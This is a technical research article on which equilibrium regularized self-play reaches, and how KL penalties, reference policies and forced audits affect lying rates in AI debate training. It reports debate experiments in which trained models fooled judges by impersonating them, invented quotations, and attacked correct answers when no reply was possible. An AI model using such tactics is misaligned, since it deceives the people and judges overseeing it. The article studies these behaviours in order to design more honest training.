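The algorithms agree in the three symmetric games and differ in the others. More computation didn't remove the differences. In the game with Top, Middle and Safe, CFR+ moved from 0.272 after 2,000 updates to 0.283 after 200,000, even as its exploitability fell.

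Leal then generated 180 random games. Each has a two-by-two core in which both players must randomize, plus one to three safe actions that always give the first player the value of the game. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged in 162 of them. R-NaD found the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, with a median error of 0.0002, while CFR+ converged to an equilibrium with lower entropy in 94%.

From these results, Leal conjectured that R-NaD always approaches the KL projection of its initial reference, which the theorem for fixed references doesn't prove.

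### Why resetting worked in these games

In the game with Top, Middle and Safe, we can prove that R-NaD must reach the projection if it converges. With the payoffs given earlier, whenever Middle earns m, Top earns −2m and Safe earns 0. Consider the quantity

Top × Middle² / Safe³,

where each name stands for that action's probability. The payoffs in one update multiply Top by exp(−2ηm) and Middle by exp(ηm), so their effects on this quantity cancel. The normalizing constant cancels too, because there are three probabilities above the line and three below. With a uniform start, the quantity is 1 for both the strategy and the reference, so the pull toward the reference doesn't change it, and neither does a reset.

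The quantity is therefore still 1 at the end. The optimal strategies have the form (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), so the final strategy must satisfy 4p³ = (1 − 3p)³. The KL projection satisfies the same equation, whose solution is p ≈ 0.218. The temperature, the step size and the timing of the resets affect whether the algorithm converges, but not which equilibrium it reaches.

The argument extends to every matrix game in which the opponent has an optimal strategy that uses all of their actions. Each of the player's optimal strategies then earns exactly v against every opposing action. If one earned more than v against some action, it would also earn more than v against the opponent's optimal strategy that uses them all, which is impossible.

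Let p and s be two optimal strategies for the player, and let x_t be the player's strategy after t updates, starting from the reference x0. Since p and s always earn the same payoff, the updates never change the difference KL(p||x_t) − KL(s||x_t). Suppose x_t converges to an optimal strategy, and take s to be that strategy. Then KL(s||x_t) goes to zero, so KL(p||x_t) approaches

KL(p||x0) − KL(s||x0).

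A divergence can't be negative, so s is at least as close to x0 as every optimal p is. Therefore s is the KL projection.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves a similar result for an algorithm with no penalty. Under a condition on the game's equilibria, the KL projection of the current strategy onto the set of equilibria does not change during the run. Since the algorithm converges, it ends at the projection of its starting strategy.

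In all of Leal's random games, the opponent has two actions and must use both. Every run of R-NaD that converged therefore had to reach the projection. The 162 successes confirm that the code works, but they add almost no evidence for the conjecture in other games.

The same quantity helps explain why averaging gives a different result. A common explanation for why CFR-type algorithms drift away from maximum entropy is that they set negative regrets to zero. To test this, Leal tried Hedge, which uses the same regrets but turns them into probabilities with a softmax. The drift was worse with Hedge, where the first player's probability of choosing Top was 0.334, compared with 0.293 with CFR, an older version of CFR+. Leal concluded that setting negative regrets to zero isn't the cause and left the question open.

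In every strategy that Hedge plays in this game, the probabilities satisfy Safe = Top^(1/3) × Middle^(2/3), so Safe's probability is small whenever Top's or Middle's is small. If play swings between mostly Top and mostly Middle, Safe is rare at both extremes, and the average strategy uses Safe less than the maximum-entropy equilibrium does. This doesn't explain CFR+'s drift, because CFR+ doesn't update probabilities by multiplying them.

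### Resetting gives a different answer in the challenge game

This proof does not cover the challenge game, because the critic's only optimal strategy is never to challenge. The game is also a counterexample to Leal's conjecture as stated.

With uniform references and temperature 1, the first regularized equilibrium has a lying rate of about 16%. After the references reset to this equilibrium, later updates don't raise the rate, so R-NaD can't reach the KL projection of the initial reference, where the lying rate is 25%.

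If the players solve each penalized game exactly before the next reset, the lying rate falls to 6.6% in the second round and 4.1% in the third, and settles at about 2.8%. By then the critic has almost stopped challenging. With a lower temperature, the critic stops sooner and the proposer keeps lying more often, at a final rate of about 16.3% at temperature 0.1 and 23.5% at 0.01.

Removing the penalty at once gives a different result. The players then shift probability toward whichever actions earn more. If they start from uniform strategies and take very small steps, the proposer ends up lying about 0.4% of the time.

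| What happens to the penalty | Final lying rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform reference stays fixed, temperature falls slowly | 25% |
| Temperature stays at 1, reference resets repeatedly | 2.8% |
| Penalty disappears at once | 0.4% |

All three procedures start from the same strategies and end at a Nash equilibrium. At first, the critic challenges often and the proposer learns to lie less. With slow cooling, the critic's challenges become rare while the proposer's penalty still matters, so the penalty raises the lying rate back to 25%. Resetting prevents this by making the proposer's greater honesty part of the new reference. If the penalty is already gone when the challenges stop, nothing raises the lying rate again.

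The critic's starting policy also matters when the penalty disappears all at once. Suppose the proposer starts out lying 10% of the time. If the critic starts by challenging half the time, the proposer ends up lying about 0.5% of the time, but if the critic starts by challenging 1% of the time, the proposer ends at about 9.4%. If the penalty shrinks slowly instead, the proposer ends at 10% in both cases.

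Perolat and colleagues' results on resetting are consistent with all of this. They proved that the players' total KL divergence from every Nash equilibrium falls at each reset, and that the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium uses all the actions. They conjectured that the strategies also converge in other games. Neither proof shows which equilibrium the players reach. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models and also proved convergence, but they assumed a unique equilibrium, so the question of selection didn't arise.

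### Why a small fixed penalty can fail

In the June paper, Leal ran magnetic mirror descent with a very small penalty to get close to a Nash equilibrium, but it failed to converge in four of the six games. In Kuhn poker, exploitability rose sharply once the penalty fell below about 0.2.

Each player responds to what the opponent has just done, so in matching pennies, for example, both overshoot and begin to circle the equilibrium. A step of size η pushes them outward by an amount proportional to η², while the penalty at temperature τ pulls them inward by an amount proportional to ητ. If τ is too small compared with η, they spiral outward, which is why the theorem of Sokota and colleagues requires a smaller step at a lower temperature.

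In matrix games, an algorithm with a fixed reference can reach both zero exploitability and maximum entropy if the step size and temperature fall together, so Leal's June conclusion that a moving reference is necessary is too strong. In a September paper, Leal traced the failures of an earlier version to step size. In the game with Top, Middle and Safe, for example, R-NaD failed to converge with the original step size but came within 0.006 of the maximum-entropy equilibrium with one a quarter as large.

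A step that is too large can also give misleading results without obviously failing. In matching pennies with one safe action, the original step gave strategies with a median exploitability of only 0.0007, but they were scattered along the set of equilibria with a standard deviation of about 0.10. One run landed near the maximum-entropy equilibrium by chance, and checking its exploitability alone would not have revealed the problem.

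Similar instability has been found in larger games. Perolat and colleagues gradually lowered the penalty in Leduc poker, a game with 936 decision points. Their best result, an exploitability of 0.10, came from stopping at a penalty of 0.05, and they warned that the algorithm might diverge at lower values. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues trained agents on five board games with an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving far from the current policy. When they removed the entropy bonus, the agent's win rate in Animal Shogi, a small variant of Japanese chess, rose to 75% and then declined.

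Resetting the reference policy allows a larger penalty, but the user still has to choose the penalty's size and how often to reset. In *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, Zhang and Stella (2026) compared the dynamics behind R-NaD with an older rule that has no reference policy, using rock-paper-scissors with changing payoffs. The R-NaD dynamics oscillated widely, while the older rule stayed closer to equilibrium.

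### How slowly is slowly enough?

A method that Benjamin Halpern proposed in 1967 gives a precise answer for a related kind of algorithm. Suppose T is an update that never increases the distance between two points, and we want a point that T leaves unchanged. Halpern's method mixes each update with a fixed anchor u:

next point = λ_k u + (1 − λ_k) T(current point).

The method converges to the fixed point closest to the anchor if the weights λ_k go to zero, their sum is infinite, and they don't fluctuate too much. *Formalization of Two Fixed-Point Algorithms in Hilbert Spaces* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

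The case where T leaves every point unchanged shows why the sum of the weights matters. The unchanged point closest to the anchor is then the anchor itself, and each step multiplies the distance to it by 1 − λ_k. This distance goes to zero if the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum is infinite. With weights 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, the method converges to the point halfway between its starting point and the anchor. *Convergence analysis of the Halpern iteration with adaptive anchoring parameters* (2025) shows more generally that whenever the method converges with weights that go to zero and have an infinite sum, its limit is the unchanged point closest to the anchor.

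The method applies to zero-sum games if T solves the game with a squared-distance penalty toward the players' current strategies. The points that T leaves unchanged are the Nash equilibria, so anchoring selects the one closest to u in ordinary distance, even though the penalty's reference point moves with the strategies. A vanishing squared-distance penalty toward u selects the same equilibrium. According to *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (2025), anchoring with weights 1/(k+2) also gives optimal guarantees for how quickly the latest strategy improves in min-max problems.

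A similar condition applies to magnetic mirror descent when its initial strategy differs from its reference. In the game with Top, Middle and Safe, each update multiplies the initial strategy's influence on the logarithm of Top × Middle² / Safe³ by 1/(1+ητ). This influence disappears only if the sum of ητ over all updates is infinite. With the largest step that Sokota and colleagues' theorem allows, ητ is τ²/L². The temperature can therefore fall in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, but not in proportion to 1/t, which would leave the result partly dependent on the initial strategy.

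### The gap in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, R-NaD reached an exact Nash equilibrium with a bluffing rate of 0.180, while the maximum-entropy equilibrium has a rate of 0.201. Leal's July paper, *The Curvature Shadow*, tries to explain the difference with the formula

gap ≈ √(2δ/κ).

Here δ is the entropy shortfall, the maximum entropy of any equilibrium minus the entropy of the one the algorithm reached. The curvature κ measures how sharply entropy falls on either side of its peak. Near the peak, a gap of size g lowers the entropy by about κg²/2, and setting this equal to δ gives the formula. In Kuhn poker, δ is 0.00083 and κ is about 4.0, which predicts a gap of 0.0204, and the measured gap is 0.0205.

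This shows that a small loss of entropy can produce a visible gap, but it doesn't explain the loss. The formula holds for any equilibrium near the peak, however the algorithm reached it, so even a biased algorithm would produce a gap that grows with the square root of δ. Leal found this pattern when varying the penalty and took it as evidence against a permanent bias, but it doesn't rule one out.

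The better evidence is that the gap shrinks with the penalty, from 0.0222 at a penalty of 0.80 to 0.0115 at 0.18. It was slightly larger at 0.15, and at 0.10 the algorithm went into a cycle with an exploitability of 0.11. So Leal couldn't observe whether the gap disappears.

In theory, R-NaD should come close to the equilibrium the limit predicts. Before the first reset, it is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform reference, applied separately at each decision. Sokota and colleagues point out that this leads to the agent quantal response equilibrium, whose limit in Kuhn poker has a bluffing rate of about 0.202. At a very low temperature, later resets should hardly change the strategy, so R-NaD should end with a bluffing rate near 0.202, about 0.001 above that of Leal's target equilibrium.

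At an ordinary temperature, however, R-NaD can reach very different equilibria. When Leal ran it from ten random starting strategies, it reached exact equilibria with bluffing rates from 0.057 to 0.258.

### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference

Leal's September paper, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tests whether a developer can use the reference to choose an equilibrium. In five games, Leal set the initial reference to each of nine target equilibria and then ran R-NaD with the usual resets. The final strategy differed from the target by 0.007 on average, with a median exploitability of 0.00005. When the reference stayed fixed at the target, the average difference was 0.002.

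Theory guarantees the fixed-reference result, because reference strategies that form a Nash equilibrium are also the regularized equilibrium at every temperature. The small error comes from the solver.

With resets, the policy could miss the target if a reset happened before it got there. In Kuhn poker, this effect was modest with a reset every 10 updates. The policy reached a bluffing rate of 0.069 when the target was 0.03, and 0.318 when the target was 0.30. The starting policy mattered little when the reference was an equilibrium. A policy that started at a bluffing rate of 0.05 ended at its reference's rate of 0.30, and one that started at 0.30 ended at its reference's rate of 0.05.

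Steering failed for some targets near the edge of the set of equilibria. In the game with Top, Middle and Safe, a target of 0.32 for Top's probability led to 0.186, which is further from the target than the maximum-entropy equilibrium is. Exact updates would have left Top's probability between about 0.218 and 0.32, because they keep the quantity Top × Middle² / Safe³ between its starting value, which was close to 1, and its value at the target. In the September experiments, Leal approximated each update by fitting a policy to it with a few gradient steps, and this probably caused the error. Larger systems could have the same problem, because training them always involves such approximations.

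Reference strategies that aren't equilibria are harder to use. If they stay fixed, the final strategies in Kuhn poker remain exploitable by 0.08 to 0.25, while the magnitude of the game's value is only about 0.056. Lowering the penalty from 2.0 to 0.35 reduced the bluffing rate from 0.311 to 0.162, close to the predicted 0.152, but exploitability was still 0.085. At a penalty of 0.25, the algorithm became unstable.

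If such references reset, the players reach an equilibrium, but the projection predicts it only roughly. When Leal tried a reference for Kuhn poker that favored cautious actions, the projection's bluffing rate was 0.029, but the final strategy's was 0.115. In June, Leal had tried references with increasing amounts of betting. The projection's bluffing rate rose throughout, but the final strategy's rate rose and then fell. Leal attributes this to the changing reference, which also makes the challenge game a counterexample.

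### How far the evidence extends

Leal is the sole author of all three papers and ran the June experiments on a personal computer. The largest game has 12 decision points, and Kuhn poker is the only game with several turns. The algorithms always had exact payoffs, whereas real training estimates them from samples. The only neural networks Leal tested had fewer than 800 parameters. In Kuhn poker, a simple network followed the reference as well as a table of probabilities did, but results from an attention network of about the same size varied 1.6 times as much between runs.

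Independent work by Sokota and colleagues supports parts of this account. They confirmed that magnetic mirror descent converges to regularized equilibria in several games, including one whose payoff matrices came from the strategy game Diplomacy. They also tested slow cooling and a moving reference in four games with several turns. Both versions matched or beat ordinary CFR, although CFR+ did best. But they measured exploitability, which can't be used to tell which Nash equilibrium the players reached.

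*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) studies Q-learning, in which players learn the value of each action from experience, with an exploration rate that acts like a temperature. It proves convergence to a unique regularized equilibrium and proposes lowering the exploration rate to choose between Nash equilibria. In one experiment, on a network of players with infinitely many equilibria, selection worked as long as every player kept exploring.

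## Has this selection been seen in trained language models?

The main debate-training studies of 2026 don't test for this selection. A test would need a KL penalty toward a known reference policy, a set of strategies known to be equally good, and a count of lies before and after training. Each study lacks at least two of these. Some experiments outside debate come closer, but they measure the variety of a model's answers or how far it moved from its starting point, not how often it lies.

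### What the debate experiments measured

In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, the solver was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the solver trained against the judge alone, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent. The solver didn't learn to do this when the game included a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

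The starting model solved slightly under 67% of the validation problems, so debate reduced wrong answers from about a third to about a quarter. These are rates of false claims, but a wrong answer to a hard problem is usually a mistake, while the selection theorem is about a player who sometimes lies when it could tell the truth without lowering its payoff. Kenton and colleagues call their training algorithm proprietary and don't mention a KL penalty.

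The critic did make things up, especially when the judge was weak. It invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. The researchers describe these bluffs but don't count them. In a separate summary, Kenton and colleagues say they accept a lying critic if the solver becomes more accurate, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They still had to limit the length of the critic's replies, because without a limit it fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed.

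Another group reported a similar experiment in July 2026. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than when the proposer trained against the judge alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. These results come from one random seed. The researchers used an ordinary policy-gradient method and mention no KL penalty in training.

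In both experiments the critic kept attacking, whereas the critic in the challenge game loses a point for an unfounded challenge and eventually stops. Conceding earns the critic almost nothing in these debates, but attacking a correct answer may still persuade the judge. Lying and honesty tie in the challenge game only because the critic stops challenging, so there is little reason to expect the same tie in these debates.

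Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, did use a KL penalty, but only for one of the two players. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. They trained the prover with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and penalized it for diverging from its base model. The estimator learned from labels supplied by stronger models, with no penalty.

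Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with the smallest model, and its probabilities were close to 50% in a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Its KL divergence from the base model hardly changed. Guan and Hou describe the agents as converging to degenerate strategies, but the prover may not have converged at all. It stayed near the base model because it hadn't learned to play, so this isn't evidence that the penalty selected one optimal strategy over another. The paper doesn't report how often the prover's claims were false before and after training.

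Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, puzzle and proof questions, and 50 critiques of each solution. Without training any models, it then calculated what would happen if each player submitted the best of several attempts. On the coding questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Choosing stronger critiques made no measurable difference. If that also holds in training, much of the benefit comes from having any critic and doesn't depend on the players reaching an equilibrium. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic.

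If several answers tie for the top score in best-of-N selection and the player picks among them at random, they keep their original odds relative to one another, as they do under a vanishing KL penalty. But Arcadia scored each solution by the judge's exact probability of a favorable verdict, which makes ties rare. It did so partly to avoid the many ties that a handful of sampled verdicts would have produced.

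| Experiment | KL penalty | False claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | None mentioned | Wrong answers counted, lies not |
| Qwen3-30B debates, July 2026 | None mentioned | Wrong answers counted, lies not |
| Guan and Hou | Prover only, toward its base model | Not reported |
| Arcadia Alignment | None, since nothing was trained | Wrong answers counted, lies not |

### Does the starting point wash out?

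In the July experiment, the researchers distinguish between where training starts, which depends on the prompts and initial weights, and where the rules and the judge push it. They suspect that the starting point's effect may disappear with enough training, but they also think a good start could lead to a better equilibrium. Under the selection theorem, by contrast, the reference policy's effect never disappears.

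These claims are compatible because the starting policy affects training only at the beginning, while a KL penalty toward a fixed reference affects every update. In the challenge game, a proposer whose reference lies 10% of the time approaches a 10% lying rate in the limit, whether it begins training by lying 1% or 90% of the time. Leal also found that the result in small games followed the reference, not the initial policy. But developers usually use one model as both the starting policy and the reference, so changing that model changes both.

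Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that the effect of the starting point disappears with training. They prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but both kinds ended up nitpicking and attacking. They also prompted the solver to give wrong answers, and training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. In both cases, though, training removed behavior that lost reward, and the theorem also predicts that losing strategies disappear, whatever the reference. The starting point should have a lasting effect only on the choice among strategies that do equally well.

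A critic prompted to mislead a weakened judge did keep inventing errors throughout training. This was probably due more to the rewards than to the prompt, because critics with the ordinary prompt also learned to bluff that judge.

When several strategies do tie, the starting policy can matter even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At similar scores, reinforcement learning left the model closer to its starting policy than supervised training did, and the model forgot less of what it knew. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does.

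They also built a small task with exact ties. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit with the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Reinforcement learning again moved the network less from its original behavior than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels did. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to that behavior made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning favored solutions near the original behavior but didn't find the closest one.

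Suppose a model gives an honest answer 40% of the time, a lie 10% of the time, and a losing answer the other 50%. The honest answer and the lie each score 1, and the losing answer scores 0. A vanishing KL penalty would remove the losing answer and keep the odds of honesty to lying at 4 to 1.

In plain policy-gradient training with a softmax, the score of answer i changes at the rate

π_i (r_i − average reward),

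where π_i is the answer's probability and r_i is its reward. The honest answer is more common than the lie, so its score rises faster even though they earn the same. By the time the losing answer is down to 1%, the odds of honesty to lying have grown to about 30 to 1. If the model had started with 10% honesty and 40% lying, the odds would be about 30 to 1 in favor of lying. The starting policy doesn't wash out here. Training exaggerates it.

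### What changing the penalty did in preference games

Some groups have used an explicit KL penalty in zero-sum games where a language model competes against itself for a preference model's approval.

Tang and colleagues come closest to showing selection among ties. In a two-dimensional toy problem where many responses are equally good, self-play without a penalty converged to a single response, while self-play with a penalty toward a uniform reference kept producing many of them. They then looked for a similar effect in Mistral-7B using self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's answers to the same prompt overlap less.

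| Penalty | Self-BLEU after three rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 0.739 |
| KL in both directions | 0.714 |
| KL(policy‖reference) | 0.691 |

The theorem's penalty, in the last row, preserved the most variety, which fits the idea that a KL penalty keeps probability on tied answers. But nobody knows which of Mistral's answers were tied, and the penalty stayed at a fixed strength, so the extra variety could also come from slightly worse answers.

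The penalty had little visible effect on honesty, which a separate reward model rated at 0.836 with no penalty, 0.831 with a KL penalty of 0.5, and 0.826 with a penalty of 1. These ratings are a model's estimates, not counts of false statements. The penalty had a larger effect on stability. Without it, the model's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while its answers grew from about 1,800 to 3,400 characters.

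Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers, resetting the reference periodically as R-NaD does. After three rounds, GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to the original's 79.5% of the time and the original's 9.6% of the time. Keeping the reference fixed gave significantly worse results. Theory predicts this if the fixed penalty keeps the model away from a Nash equilibrium, but the result doesn't show which equilibrium either version was approaching.

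### How to test it directly

None of these studies isolates selection among equally good equilibria. The challenge game would be a good first test because its optimal lying rates are known exactly.

A program would show the proposer a red or green light, chosen at random, and the proposer would report the color. The critic would see only the report and answer with one word, "accept" or "challenge". The program would then assign the payoffs from the original challenge game. There is no judge, so the payoffs are the same whether an accepted report is true or false. Researchers should measure lying separately for each color, because the critic could learn that reports of one color are less reliable.

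To make the reference policies, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on different mixtures of true and false reports. They would then train each proposer with a KL penalty toward its own reference, and repeat the training at lower and lower temperatures. If the critic's reference challenges half the time, the predicted lying rates are:

| Reference lying rate | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.03 | Limit |
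|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 21.5% | 25% |

The predicted increase in lying as the temperature falls is distinctive. If the proposers all became honest instead, the theorem would be a poor guide to this kind of training, though still correct about exact equilibria.

Swapping the starting policy and the reference would separate their effects. One proposer would start as the 2% liar with a penalty toward the 50% liar, and another would start as the 50% liar with a penalty toward the 2% liar. The theorem predicts that they end near 25% and 2%, respectively. Running both again without the penalty would show how much the starting policy matters by itself.

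Some details of training could spoil the test. At temperature 0.1, a critic facing the proposer with the 10% reference challenges only about once in 500 debates, so sampled rewards would be very noisy. Because the critic's answer is one word, the program can instead calculate the expected payoff from the model's probability of answering "challenge". Standard GRPO would also need a change because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. This makes the effective temperature fall as the rewards become more alike, even if the penalty's nominal weight stays the same.

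Leal's small-game experiments are a useful model for the statistics. Most of them used 20 random seeds, and Leal checked whether the results fell within a preset margin of 0.05 rather than counting the lack of a significant difference as success. Measuring a lying rate near 20% to within one percentage point would take about 6,000 reports. The July experiment cost about $250 for a 100-step run, so testing three references and three temperatures with 20 seeds each would take 180 runs and cost about $45,000. One-word replies would be much cheaper, although runs at low temperatures may need more steps.

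A later test could use a real judge and questions with known answers. The hard part would be finding lies that tie with honest answers. At temperature 0.03, their win rates would have to differ by much less than 3 percentage points. If both win about half the time, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points takes roughly 56,000 debates of each kind. The researchers would also have to repeat the measurement after training, because lies that tie with honest answers against the original critic might not tie against the trained one.

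## What would make the selected equilibrium honest?

A designer can make the selected equilibrium more honest by penalizing lies, starting from a more honest reference policy, or rewarding honesty directly. All three work in the challenge game, but they differ in how low the temperature must be and which lies someone must already be able to recognize.

### Forcing some challenges

Suppose the program running the challenge game forces a challenge in a random fraction ε of debates, whatever the critic chooses. The total probability of a challenge, Q, is then at least ε. An honest proposer earns Q on average and a lying one earns −3Q, so lying earns at least 4ε less than honesty however the critic plays. For any ε above zero, complete honesty is therefore the proposer's only optimal strategy, and the limit is honest.

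How quickly play gets there depends on the temperature. The proposer's softmax equation gives

p/(1 − p) = p0/(1 − p0) × exp(−4Q/τ) ≤ p0/(1 − p0) × exp(−4ε/τ),

so τ has to be small compared with 4ε. The table shows the equilibrium lying rates when the reference lies 10% of the time and the critic's reference challenges half the time.

| Temperature | No forced challenges | 1% forced | 10% forced |
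|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.0% | 2.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

With 1% forced challenges, the lying rate first rises and then falls as the temperature drops, because the critic stops making voluntary challenges before the temperature is low enough for the forced ones to matter. The rate reaches 0.1% only when the temperature is down to about 0.0085.

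Solving the bound for ε gives the number of forced challenges that guarantees a target lying rate p1:

ε = (τ/4) × [log(p0/(1 − p0)) − log(p1/(1 − p1))].

Getting from 10% to 0.1% requires forcing challenges in 11.8% of debates at temperature 0.1 and in 1.2% at temperature 0.01. If a person needs half an hour to settle each challenge, 10,000 debates would take about 590 hours at the higher temperature and 59 at the lower. But the lower temperature may not save time overall, because cutting the temperature tenfold can require a hundred times as many updates, according to the convergence bound of Sokota and colleagues. The total number of forced challenges could then rise tenfold.

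Forced challenges can remove lying even from games whose only equilibrium includes it. If an accepted lie earns the proposer c, honesty strictly dominates once the forced challenge rate ε is above c/(4 + c), the rate at which the critic challenges in the ordinary equilibrium. At c = 1, the critic challenges 20% of the time and the proposer lies 20% of the time. Forcing challenges in 21% of debates makes the limit honest, with almost no increase in challenges. Commitment helps because a critic who is free to stop challenging an honest proposer will do so. Game theorists have long studied this advantage in inspection games, where an inspector checks whether someone is breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

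Harsher penalties are a poor substitute if the inspector can still choose when to inspect. In the standard inspection game, the inspector checks just often enough to make the violator indifferent between violating and complying. A harsher punishment therefore leads to fewer inspections and, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains, does not change the equilibrium rate of violations. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, which models an AI solver and an AI auditor. Doubling the difference between the solver's reward and its punishment halves the equilibrium audit rate and leaves the solver's misconduct unchanged.

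Debate partly avoids this problem because the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, so a harsher penalty also makes justified challenges more rewarding. Forced challenges avoid it entirely because their rate is fixed. Raising the penalty for a caught lie from 3 to 39 would raise the proposer's expected loss from lying from 4ε to 40ε, so 0.1% forced challenges would deter lying as well as 1% did with the smaller penalty.

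The proposer must not be able to predict which debates the program will pick. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has m inspections to use over n periods. It shows that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side plans, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. If getting caught ends the game with no further penalty, every set of m periods should be equally likely. A debate designer could likewise spread the audits at random without first estimating how much the proposer lies.

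### When a challenge doesn't expose the lie

The best objection to forced challenges is that the judge may not recognize a lie even after somebody has challenged it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models imperfect inspection with a probability λ that an inspected violator gets caught. In the challenge game, let λ be the probability that the judge rules against a challenged lie, and φ the probability that the judge wrongly rules against a challenged truth. A challenged lie then earns 1 − 4λ on average and a challenged truth earns 1 − 4φ, so forced challenges make lying cost

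4ε(λ − φ).

A judge who rules against half of the challenged lies and a tenth of the challenged truths keeps 40% of the incentive, so the designer needs two and a half times as many forced challenges. If λ equals φ, forced challenges achieve nothing. If φ is larger, perhaps because the lie is more fluent than the truth, forced challenges make lying the better strategy. This could happen in practice, because in the Qwen3-30B debates of July 2026 the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

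Audits that take less work also tend to lower λ. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) compared full audits of an AI agent's report with spot checks of one randomly chosen claim, and the results differed by no more than the variation between random seeds. The paper attributes this to deterrence. But if a report contains four claims and only one is false, checking one at random finds the lie a quarter of the time, and the bound above would require four times as many audits. Spot checks save effort only when a lie creates several inconsistencies, or when the deterrent was stronger than necessary.

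Some lies are almost impossible to locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debater who claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a test showing that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals, claims that none contains a factor, and subdivides whichever interval the opponent disputes. If the smaller factor has 300 digits and each step makes ten intervals, random challenges find it with a probability of roughly 1 in 10^300, which is too low for any practical rate of forced challenges to compensate.

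In the prover-estimator protocol, nobody has to locate the flaw, but the incentive for a correct answer shrinks with each level of the argument. The incentive is about 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a wrong answer lowers the prover's payoff by about 1/256. By the same softmax calculation, reducing wrong answers from 10% to 0.1% would require a temperature of about 0.0008.

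A designer can also train the judge to recognize more lies. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school math in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing a smaller verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on examples of both. After the first round, none of the sneaky attacks the researchers tried within 8,000 training steps fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fifth round.

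This training needs questions with known answers, and the helpful prover it produced solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correctness. In a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed, people under time pressure became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. So a judge trained this way may recognize lies that a person would miss, but only if they are similar to the lies in its training.

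### Starting from a more honest reference

Changing the reference requires no extra challenges, but it makes the limit more honest only if the new reference lies less than 25% of the time.

An honest reference also reduces how often challenges must be forced. Each tenfold reduction in the reference odds of lying lowers the required forced-challenge rate ε by (τ/4) × log 10. At temperature τ = 0.1, that is a reduction of 5.8 percentage points.

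The main difficulty is knowing how honest the reference is. Suppose a developer tests a model on the kinds of questions that make up 90% of its work, and it lies on 0.1% of them. On the remaining 10%, which nobody tested, it lies 15% of the time. Out of 10,000 questions, it lies on 9 of the tested kind and 150 of the untested kind, or 1.6% overall. This is far below the 25% cap, so the limit leaves all 159 lies in place. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help. After 3,000 honest answers in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that the lying rate is below 0.1%, but only for questions drawn the same way.

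Forced challenges reach the untested questions if the program picks debates at random. With 1% forced challenges at temperature 0.01, the 15% lying rate would fall to about 0.3% if the judge can recognize those lies.

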